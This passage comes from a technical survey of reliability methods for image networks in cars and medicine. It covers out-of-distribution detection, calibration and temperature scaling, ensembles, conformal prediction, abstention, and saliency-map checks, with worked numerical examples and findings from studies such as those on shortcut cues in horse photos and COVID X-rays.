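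Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the 96.1% may also mislead. The method uses the network's early layers, which respond to edges and colours, so it is good at detecting images from a different scanner or hospital. It did much worse when the images came from the same scanner and institution and only the type of tumour was new. The researchers also tuned the methods on a separate portion of the same near-OOD collections, and this method learns its layer weights from unfamiliar examples, which engineers cannot collect for inputs they have not foreseen.

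Scores based on the networks' outputs did badly because the networks were often more confident about unfamiliar images than familiar ones. When the instrument classifier answered "grasper", it gave that answer an average probability of 79% on familiar images and 94% on images from robotic kidney surgery in pigs, which used different instruments. The average AUROC of these scores on the pig images was 34%, worse than guessing.

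Detectors miss many unfamiliar images at a practical threshold. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet. When the threshold accepted 95% of familiar images, scores based on the networks' outputs also let through more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average. On Gutbrod and colleagues' near-OOD images, ViM let through 49% and the maximum softmax probability let through 92%.

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag a familiar object in unfamiliar conditions. Zhang and colleagues argue that it should not, since a person would still call a blurry dog a dog. When they added corrupted, restyled and newly collected photographs to ImageNet's familiar images, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than ten points. Gutbrod and colleagues reply that in medicine, where training data are scarce, detecting a changed scanner may be more useful than relying on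 the network to work despite the change. Which view applies depends on the network. For example, an alarm for fog is a nuisance if tests show that a pedestrian detector works in light fog, but it is useful if the detector was never trained on fog, even though pedestrians are a familiar class.

### Small unfamiliar objects in road scenes

In nearly all these experiments, the detector gives one score to a whole image, but on a road an unfamiliar object may be a tyre that covers a tiny part of the picture. A tyre 50 pixels wide and 40 high covers about 0.1% of a camera image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. If every normal pixel scored 0.1 and every tyre pixel 0.9, the tyre would raise the average for the whole image by less than 0.001, so the detector has to score smaller regions.

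Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel to a class such as road or car, so a detector can score each pixel separately. But a threshold that accepts 95% of normal pixels also flags about 100,000 normal pixels in every image. Many of these are likely to lie along the edges of ordinary objects, where a pixel could belong to either side. The system therefore needs further rules to decide which groups of flagged pixels form an object. Houben and colleagues described two early studies, one comparing methods designed for whole images and the other training a network to separate known from unknown patches. Neither used features designed to find whole unfamiliar objects.

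Object detectors draw boxes around the kinds of object they are trained to find. An unfamiliar object may get no box, so a score calculated for each box cannot warn about it. Houben and colleagues mention a system in which a second network judges whether each detected object is normal. This still depends on the first network detecting the object. Hodge and colleagues describe a more recent method that takes features for each object from the layers most sensitive to unfamiliar data and feeds them to a small extra network. Because real unfamiliar objects are scarce, the method's developers trained the extra network on adversarially altered versions of familiar images. Whether it flags a real mattress on the road as unfamiliar depends on how closely the mattress's features resemble those of the altered images.

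The large benchmarks test only classification, so the AUROC figures above do not measure how often a car would notice debris on the road. Zhang and colleagues left segmentation and object detection to a later version, and Gutbrod and colleagues list the restriction to classification as a limitation.

### False alarms when unfamiliar frames are rare

Benchmarks contain thousands of unfamiliar images, while a car may go for hours without meeting one. A detector that accepts 95% of normal frames flags the other 5%, which at ten frames a second is 1,800 false alarms an hour. If one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the detector catches 80% of those, it raises about three correct alarms an hour, so only about 0.16% of its alarms are correct. The benchmark results suggest that 80% is optimistic for near-OOD images.

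Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar frames. With the two bell curves from the earlier example, a threshold that flags one normal frame in 10,000 would cut false alarms to fewer than four an hour but catch only 4% of the unfamiliar frames.

These calculations treat each frame separately, but unfamiliar frames usually come in runs because an object stays in view for a while. The system can therefore use a voting rule, like Pai's for no-entry signs, and raise an alarm only if at least six of the ten frames in a second exceed the threshold. If the unfamiliar frames filled whole seconds and the detector's errors were independent from frame to frame, the rule would catch 97% of the unfamiliar seconds and give one false alarm in about 100 hours. About 97% of the alarms would be real.

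If all ten frames in a second always gave the same result, voting would not help. The detector would raise 180 false alarms an hour, one for every flagged second, and again only 0.16% of its alarms would be real. As with missed pedestrians, real results are probably closer to this case than to independence, because a low sun or a wet lens can raise the score for minutes. Averaging over a longer period helps only if the causes of false alarms pass more quickly than the unfamiliar objects do, and it delays the alarm. At 70 km/h, the highest speed in SMIRK's operational design domain, a car travels 19 metres in one second.

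An engineer therefore cannot calculate a detector's false alarm rate in a moving car from a benchmark of separate photographs. The useful measurement is the number of false alarms per hour in long recordings of ordinary driving, with the voting rule switched on. These recordings need no unfamiliar objects, so they are fairly easy to collect. Measuring how many unfamiliar objects the detector catches is harder, because each object counts as roughly one test case, however many frames show it.

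### Can detection work in principle?

In a 2022 paper, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that without restrictions on the data, more training data won't necessarily produce a good detector. The detector learns only from familiar examples, which may not be enough to determine whether a different input is also familiar. If the training images show only red and blue signs, a green sign could be a rare familiar sign or an unfamiliar one, and any rule for classifying it will be wrong in one of those cases.

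Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened part of this result. They showed that detection can be impossible to learn even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap and the amount of training data needed may vary from case to case without limit. They also found conditions that make it possible. One condition is that every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept whatever lies within τ of a training example and reject the rest, which is a nearest-neighbour score with τ as its threshold. With enough examples, it accepts nearly all familiar inputs and no unfamiliar ones.

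"Enough" can be a very large number. Ten measurements with ten possible values each already give ten billion combinations, and images contain far more than ten numbers. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and Li, 2024) also notes that some conditions behind the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, which explains how detectors can succeed on benchmarks despite the theorems. But familiar data cannot confirm a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so the safety argument has to state the gap as an assumption and give reasons for it.

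Li and colleagues argue that the usual scores measure something other than unfamiliarity. Output-based scores measure the network's uncertainty about which known class is correct, and feature-based scores measure whether the features are unusual. A network that separates cats from dogs may confidently classify an aeroplane as a cat if the aeroplane has the features the network uses to tell the two animals apart.

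They demonstrated this with a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two almost coincided, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 54%. Familiar inputs can also be mistaken for unfamiliar ones. ImageNet photographs that show several objects produce uncertain predictions even though they are familiar, and output-based scores separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 60%.

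To test how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with a very large pretrained network, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult set was more than five points below perfect. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a more complex classifier might extract more from the same features. The best ordinary detectors did consistently worse than the linear classifier. Larger networks and broader pretraining brought slow improvement.

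They also argue that measuring disagreement among several trained networks cannot solve the problem, because enough familiar data removes the networks' uncertainty even though unfamiliar inputs remain.

A safety engineer might argue that unfamiliarity is the wrong thing to detect. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings. It should be able to avoid obstacles under a black ceiling too, so an alarm about the ceiling would be useless. Similarly, the surgical networks hardly responded to smoke in parts of the image away from the instruments. A score that overlooks irrelevant novelty can be better for safety than one that detects all novelty. However, the score also gives no warning about the aeroplane that looks like a cat, which the network gets wrong. A network can also be wrong about a familiar image, so engineers need to measure how well a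 score predicts wrong answers as well as how well it detects new data.

### Using detection in a safety argument

Hodge and colleagues advise engineers to decide what a detector must achieve before they build it. A requirement such as "robust detection" is impossible to check, so they recommend stating how many unfamiliar inputs the detector must catch and how many false alarms it may raise. These numbers should be based on the hazards. If a car may brake for a false alarm only once in 100 hours, and it processes 3.6 million frames in that time, a detector that judges each frame separately may raise only one false alarm in 3.6 million frames.

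They consider a low rate of missed unfamiliar inputs more important than a high AUROC, because AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Too many false alarms also compromise safety, since they slow the system down and operators stop trusting it. Whether an input is familiar does not determine whether it is safe. A network can handle an unfamiliar scene correctly, but the safety case does not cover that scene if it lies outside the operational design domain (ODD). The safety argument therefore has to show how a missed input or a false alarm affects the whole vehicle.

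A detector built into the network needs little extra computation, but it depends on how well the network has learned, so a fault in training can make both unreliable. A separate detector can give more independent evidence but takes more computing time. Hodge and colleagues found that few papers report running times and even fewer report the worst case, which engineers need to know for a braking system. Zhang and colleagues found that some detectors took orders of magnitude longer to run than the simplest scores.

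Detection is also useful before a car reaches the road. During data collection, it can find gaps in the training images and pictures that don't belong. During testing, it can reveal parts of the ODD that the network has not learned. However, the labels need checking first. Hodge and colleagues cite a study of 20 detection methods in which wrong labels in the training data clearly reduced performance. In that study, many methods could not tell misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

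They recommend monitoring both single inputs and longer trends after deployment. A lighting failure in a warehouse changes every image at once, but the crops around a farm robot change over weeks, possibly without any single image looking unusual. Comparing the distribution of recent inputs with that of the training data can reveal these slow changes. If a change persists, engineers may have to retrain the network and the detector, and revise the ODD and the safety case, because the original evidence covers conditions in which the robot no longer operates.

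## Experiments on whether a network knows when it is wrong

Engineers would like each answer to come with a confidence that matches its chance of being right, because detecting unfamiliar inputs is not enough to decide whether to trust a particular answer. They can roughly achieve this for images like those they have already collected, but the match usually gets worse when conditions change.

### Noise in the data and gaps in training

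Some uncertainty, called aleatoric, comes from the data. If a distant figure covers only four pixels, people may disagree about whether it is a pedestrian or a post, and more training images won't help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the network's training, which may not have included electric scooters, for example, and better data or training can reduce it. An engineer who could tell the two apart would know whether to buy a better camera or collect more pictures.

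A common method compares several networks trained for the same task:

uncertainty of the average prediction = average uncertainty of the single predictions + disagreement between them.

Suppose two networks each assign a 50% probability that an image shows a pedestrian. Their predictions match, so the method attributes the uncertainty to ambiguity in the image and counts it as aleatoric. If one network assigns 100% and the other 0%, the average is again 50%, but the method counts all of the uncertainty as epistemic because it comes from the difference between their predictions.

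In practice, the two estimates tend to be correlated. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language models, cites an experiment with networks trained on ImageNet in which the correlation between the estimates was almost perfect. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested two common methods and found that neither could separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

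Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* that researchers do not agree on a definition of uncertainty. They built 13 datasets with real inputs and artificial answers, so they could calculate the true uncertainty, and tested 17 methods. Most of the methods measured how widely plausible predictions varied and missed the network's own systematic error. The datasets were tables of numbers rather than images, but a car could have the same problem. If five networks trained on the same pictures all mistook a scooter rider for a pedestrian, a method that measures their disagreement would give a low uncertainty.

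### Calibration

Calibration requires less than separating the sources of uncertainty. A network is calibrated if, among all the answers to which it gives a confidence p, a share p is correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort test images into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of images:

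ECE = Σ (images in bin / all images) · |accuracy − average confidence|.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 images.

| Average confidence | Images | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 5 points |
| 75% | 200 | 130 | 65% | 10 points |
| 95% | 700 | 630 | 90% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6 percentage points. The result depends partly on how the engineers choose the bins. A low ECE does not mean the confidence is useful. This network is right on 81% of the images, so its ECE would be zero if it gave every answer a confidence of 81%.

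Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of the time were much too confident, although a small network of an older design was well calibrated. They explain that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. In one experiment, this late stage of training lowered the error on test images from 29% to 27% but made the predicted probabilities less well calibrated.

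Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the outputs z of the last layer by a single number T before applying softmax:

p = softmax(z/T).

Engineers choose T using labelled images kept out of training. If a network outputs 4 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "no pedestrian", its confidence is 98% with T = 1 and 88% with T = 2. Changing T doesn't change which output is largest, so the network's answers stay the same. Guo and colleagues found this simple correction surprisingly effective on most datasets, but they assumed that the images used to choose T and the test images came from the same source.

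### Bayesian networks, dropout and ensembles

Other methods use many networks instead of one. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each, and it averages its predictions over that distribution. Nobody can calculate this average exactly for a large network. Variational inference approximates it by learning a typical value and a spread for each weight, then drawing random weights for every run.

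Monte Carlo dropout is an approximation that needs less computation. It switches off a random selection of units, runs the network, repeats this many times and averages the results. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared these methods on data increasingly different from the training data. For images, they used 16 kinds of disturbance in the style of ImageNet-C at five strengths, giving 80 disturbed versions of each test set. The table shows the ECE in percentage points for the median version and the 75th percentile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

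| Method | Runs per image | Networks stored | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 1 | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 128 | 1 | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Variational inference | 128 | up to 2 | 6.4 | 18.7 | – | – |
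| Ensemble of ten | 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Calibration got worse with every method as the disturbance got stronger, and good calibration on ordinary test images did not predict good calibration on disturbed ones. Ensembles were the most dependable method overall. Single networks with twice as many filters per layer were no better calibrated than the originals, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone.

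There were exceptions. Variational inference did best on shifted handwritten digits, but the researchers could not get it to work well on ImageNet. On ad-click data, temperature scaling made the probabilities worse than no correction, and dropout outperformed ensembles when the shift was severe.

Ensembles and dropout need less computation than the table suggests, because five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble and dropout gained little beyond about five runs. At ten images a second, an ensemble of five needs 50 network runs a second. It also needs five times as much training and memory as a single network.

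### Newer networks, real shifts and detectors

Overconfidence is no longer universal. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer designs, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 9.4 points, which temperature scaling cut to 1.6. On distorted photographs, the ECE of these networks at first fell without any correction, because distortion raises confidence relative to accuracy and so offset their underconfidence.

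For the same reason, correcting a network's underconfidence can make its calibration worse. Temperature scaling increased EVA's expected calibration error (ECE) by 1.8 points at the fourth of five levels of disturbance and by 3.4 points at the fifth. When Hekler and colleagues retrained some of the networks on skin images, the advantage disappeared and calibration again got worse as errors increased. They attribute the difference to pretraining on huge numbers of similar images, which medical engineers rarely have.

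Tests with artificial blur and noise may also be poor predictors of how a network will behave at a new hospital or with a new camera. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 networks on eight tasks with real shifts, including new X-ray machines, new tissue stains and wildlife cameras in new places. Networks adapted from large pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and using ensembles of three networks improved calibration for both kinds. The best results came from ensembles of adapted networks, with temperature scaling applied to each network before averaging.

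For single networks, the most effective step was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the images used to choose T. About one texture for every ten ordinary images was enough. Calibration on ordinary images often got worse, presumably because the textures led to a higher T, which lowers confidence on all images. In ensembles, adding textures often made results worse.

Even with these methods, networks remain poorly calibrated under severe shift. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), an ensemble was right 57.5% of the time on the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images and had an ECE of 20.6 points, compared with 25.1 for dropout. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested networks that interpret satellite images. Under heavy artificial cloud, one had an ECE of 40.0 points before temperature scaling and 40.3 after it. Engineers had chosen the temperature using clear images,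 which contain no information about the effect of cloud.

Detectors are harder to calibrate than classifiers because, as *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) explains, a detector's confidence also depends on how well the box fits, and most of the image is background. The paper cites a study in which well-designed corrections applied after training beat methods used during training. Results for one kind of detector may not apply to another. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports that methods developed for flat images worked poorly for detecting objects in three dimensions in nuScenes, a driving dataset with ten classes and crowded scenes. A missed pedestrian gets no box, so a detector can miss many pedestrians even if the boxes it does produce are perfectly calibrated.

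### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which the section on running systems used to limit perception errors, gives a guarantee instead of a corrected probability. The network's single answer becomes a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the basic procedure. With 999 calibration images and an error target of 10%, it works like this:

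1. Run the network on 999 labelled images that it did not see in training.
2. Give each image the score s = 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct class.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold q. For n images and an error target α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new image, output every class for which 1 − p is at most q.

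If q is 0.85, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 15%. An image that the network rates as 60% car, 30% van and 10% truck gets the set "car or van".

The proof adds the unknown score of the new image's correct class to the other 999, making 1,000 scores. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank. It is therefore among the 900 smallest with 90% probability, and in that case the set contains the correct class. This guarantee holds however bad the network is, but a bad network produces sets too large to be useful.

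The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets and new images. For one particular calibration set of about 1,000 images, the true coverage, meaning the share of new images whose prediction set contains the right answer, typically lies between 88% and 92%.

The method assumes that the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. This holds if the 999 calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 images is equally probable. It fails if engineers calibrate on daytime images and the car drives at night, when scores tend to be higher. It can also fail if all the calibration images are successive frames from one drive.

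Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, demonstrated this with networks that detect tumours in tissue. Coverage matched the promised level on new images from the three hospitals that supplied the training data, but not on images from two other hospitals. It also missed that level when only the proportion of tumour images changed. Recalibrating with 1,000 labelled images from the new hospitals restored coverage.

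### Groups that the average hides

Even when the guarantee holds, it can hide a dangerous failure. Suppose 5% of the pedestrians a car meets appear at night. If the sets contain the right answer for 94% of pedestrians by day and 14% at night, the average is still the guaranteed 90% (0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 14%). Mehrtens and colleagues found a milder case in skin images, where the sets contained the right answer more often than required for harmless moles and less often than required for melanoma, a dangerous cancer.

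Engineers can calibrate day and night separately, each with its own threshold, and the guarantee then holds for both. They can do the same for each class by comparing every candidate class with its own threshold. But each group needs its own labelled images, and rare groups have few. With 100 night images, the true coverage at night could easily be from about 84% to 95%. Engineers must also choose the groups in advance, so a guarantee for night doesn't apply separately to pedestrians in dark coats at night.

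Weighting the calibration images can help when the mix of conditions changes but the images within each condition do not. Suppose 50 of the 999 calibration images show night scenes, but the car will drive at night half the time. Engineers give each night image a weight of about 10 and each day image about 0.5, then find the threshold from the weighted scores. This restores average coverage for the new mix. However, the 999 weighted images are worth only about 190 equally weighted ones, and there is still no separate coverage guarantee for night images.

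Often nobody knows the new mix of data. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested methods that adapt to an unknown mix on many mixtures of 26 kinds of data. The adaptive methods met their coverage target on every mixture, while the standard procedure missed it on some. A method designed for the worst mixture also met the target, but its sets covered the truth far more often than required, which makes them larger and less informative. For data that drift slowly, Angelopoulos and Bates describe a version of conformal prediction that gives recent examples more weight. A theorem limits the loss of coverage, but the limit depends on how far the data have drifted, which engineers can only estimate.

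*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of calibration to set the confidence below which an object detector discards a box, a margin around each box, and the set of possible classes. To limit missed pedestrians, for example, engineers can define the loss for each image as the share of its pedestrians that the detector misses. In the basic calculation for a 10% target, they then lower the confidence threshold until the losses on 999 calibration images add up to at most 99. A lower threshold also lets through more false detections.

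In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) calibrate each coordinate of a bounding box separately and divide the allowed error among the coordinates, as Geng and colleagues divided it among regions. Calibrating each class separately improved coverage and hardly widened the boxes.

Prediction sets are less helpful when there are only two classes. A set containing both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" is certain to be correct, but it doesn't help the car decide whether to brake. A system could reach 90% coverage by giving this set 90% of the time and a wrong answer the other 10%. Mehrtens and colleagues also warn against trusting only the sets that contain a single class, because the coverage guarantee does not apply to them separately.

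### Letting the network abstain

Selective prediction is designed for that purpose. The network answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate among the answers but leaves more images unanswered. In the calibration example above, the error rate is 19% if the network answers for every image. If it answers only for the 700 images in the most confident bin, the error rate falls to 10%, but the network abstains on the other 30% of the images.

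A perfect ranking would put all 810 correct answers ahead of the 190 wrong ones, so the 700 highest-ranked answers would contain no errors. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces shortfalls from this ideal to five sources: ambiguous images, a network too limited for the task, a confidence score that ranks answers badly, too few test images, and imperfect training or changed conditions.

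Temperature scaling hardly helps, because it changes the confidence values but rarely their order. In the example, it could lower the 95% to about 90%, which would match the network's actual accuracy, but the network would still answer essentially the same 700 images and make the same 70 mistakes. A network's confidence can be well calibrated and still be poor at separating its errors from its correct answers.

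Researchers disagree about how much ensembles improve the ranking. Rabanser and Papernot favour scores that combine several networks or use more of a network's internal features. Mehrtens and colleagues cite comparisons in which such methods did not consistently beat the plain confidence of one network. Those comparisons are consistent with Ovadia and colleagues' ECE results, because a method can improve the probabilities without improving their order. An engineer who wants the network to abstain should therefore compare the methods' error rates when each answers the same share of images.

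Engineers can also choose the threshold so that the error rate among the answers the network gives stays below a target with high probability. Mehrtens and colleagues found that they could guarantee higher accuracy on the tumour task with 10,000 calibration images than with 1,000. Road-safety targets require more data. To be 95% confident that a detector misses fewer than one in 10,000 of the pedestrians on whom it gives an answer, engineers would need about 30,000 independent cases with no misses.

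Abstaining makes a system safer only if something more reliable can take over in time. A radiologist can look again at a scan, but a car approaching a possible pedestrian has only a second or two. Like average coverage, the overall share of images answered can also hide a group on which the network often abstains. A detector that answers on 95% of images may abstain on most pedestrians at night, and its low error rate would then be measured mainly on pedestrians who were easy to detect.

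## Inspecting what happens inside the network

A network can give the right answer with well-calibrated confidence and still rely on something irrelevant, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. Test images from the same source contain the same cue, so the measured error rate stays low. Engineers therefore also examine which parts of an image, and which features inside the network, led to an answer. These methods have exposed real faults, but they have also missed faults that researchers planted, and some produce convincing pictures that hardly depend on the network.

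### Tracing an answer back to pixels

Attribution methods give each pixel a number for its contribution to an answer and usually display the numbers as a heat map. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in the pixel would change the score. Suppose the score for "pedestrian" rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the brightness of a reflective vest goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 1. If the vest has brightness 1, a tiny change in brightness doesn't change the score, so the gradient is 0 and the vest appears irrelevant on the map.

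Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline image x̄, often plain black, and changing it gradually into the real image x. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the formula, which for pixel i is

attribution = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here S is the class score, and the integral is the average gradient along the path from the baseline to the image. In the example, the gradient is 2 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 1. The vest's brightness differs from the baseline by 1, so its attribution is 1, which is the whole score. In general, the attributions add up to the image's score minus the baseline's score. A pixel that equals its baseline always gets zero attribution, so with a black baseline, a man's black coat can never show up on the map.

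Grad-CAM calculates gradients for the last layer that has a spatial layout, often a grid of only 7 by 7 positions, so its maps are blurry. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn, back to the input pixels.

### Concepts and substitute models

Concept methods test whether a network responds to a particular feature, such as a pedestrian's shape, their movement blur or the zebra crossing behind them. A heat map that marks the pedestrian's legs can't distinguish between these. In TCAV, the best-known concept method, an engineer collects pictures with and without zebra crossings and records the network's activations, the values of its units in one layer. A simple program finds the direction from the activations without crossings to those with them, called the concept vector. The engineer then checks, for many pedestrian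 images, whether moving the activations slightly in that direction raises the "pedestrian" score. If it does for nearly all of them, the network probably treats crossings as evidence of pedestrians. TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of.

Another approach is to use a model that people can read. LIME hides parts of one image, records how the network's score changes, and fits a simple formula to the results, which describes the network only for images similar to that one. A concept bottleneck model replaces the network. It first predicts named concepts, such as "has wheels", and then derives the answer from them, so a person can check or correct the concepts. The training images need labels for every concept. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) instead redesigns a vision transformer so that engineers can separate the influence of each image patch.

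### Faults that inspection has found

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep network with a classifier that used an older technique, Fisher vectors, on PASCAL VOC, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. Both recognised horses very accurately. But on some pictures, the network's heat map marked the horse and rider, while the older classifier's marked a source tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

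The researchers then cut out the tag, which greatly weakened the older classifier's answer but hardly affected the network's. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the pictures were collected automatically from Flickr, where horse photographs very often carried a copyright watermark. The organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC challenge had overlooked the tags for years.

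The deep network had also learned a shortcut, using plain blue padding as a cue for "aeroplane". It needed square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges, which put plain blue borders around photographs of the sky. They had inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing the shortcut. They found it only when a program grouped similar heat maps and the aeroplane pictures fell into several distinct groups. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

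During the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks using similar data. The 112,120 negative images came from one American hospital, and the 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore also distinguished positive images from negative ones.

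The networks, which predicted COVID-19 from chest X-rays, did well on held-out images from the same sources as their training data but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. Heat maps sometimes marked the lungs but often marked the letters that show left and right, which suggested that the networks relied on differences in the letters' style between the two sources. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped these letters between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the expected direction, and by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, because patients' positions differed between the sources.

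Here the test at other hospitals showed that something was wrong, and the heat maps helped to identify what. Such a test can miss a shortcut that also works at the other hospitals. The difference in patients' positions carried over to the Spanish data, so part of the remaining performance still came from that shortcut.

### Maps that survive a scrambled network

A heat map that explains a network should change if the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first, and comparing the maps before and after each step. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed clearly. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values at each ReLU, produced almost the same map even when all the weights were random. Its maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple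 program that outlines objects without training.

After randomisation, the signs of the integrated gradients attributions no longer agreed with the originals, but the outline of the bird in the picture was still visible because the formula multiplies by the image. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that without this multiplication the maps do respond to randomisation.

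In a second experiment, the 2018 study trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits.

Critics accept that a map should depend on the network but dispute what these tests measure. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that maps of pure noise get nearly the best possible score, since two unrelated noise patterns have almost nothing in common. They also argued that maps should stay somewhat similar when the later layers are randomized. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the later layers cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank whether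 or not the later layers are random. In their own tests, which blurred the regions each map rated highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients.

The argument about early layers doesn't explain why a map stays the same when every layer is random. The choice of task also affects whether a method passes the check. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the answer, and guided backpropagation passed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) found that a smoothed version of guided backpropagation failed on one of several detectors. An engineer should therefore run the check on the network and method in use, treat a failure as a warning, and not use the scores to rank methods.

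### Looking for a planted fault

Even a map that depends on the network may not help a person find a fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they added a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to every image of one class. They counted a network as affected if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

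They then compared heat maps with an ideal map that marks only the cue, on a scale where 1 means identical and two unrelated photographs score almost 0. For hand X-rays with a tag, integrated gradients scored 0.67 on affected networks, but also 0.46 on sound networks, which ignored the tag. On the dog pictures, plain gradient maps scored slightly higher for sound networks (0.76) than for affected ones (0.71). Because a heat map can highlight a tag that the network ignores, a highlighted tag is only a reason to run a test like the Ferrari one. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur.

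Someone who doesn't suspect a tag may only look at images without one. On such hand X-rays, the maps of affected and sound networks differed for three of the four methods, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which the researchers' own scale classes as weak. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all, and proposes a way to measure how much explanations differ between affected and sound networks. An engineer with only one network has no sound copy to compare it with, so such differences help only if a person or a program can recognise them without one.

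The researchers also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, and asked whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. Only one of the two groups received a warning about possible misleading cues. The table shows the median answer on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation shown | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Affected network, no warning | Affected network, warning |
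|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

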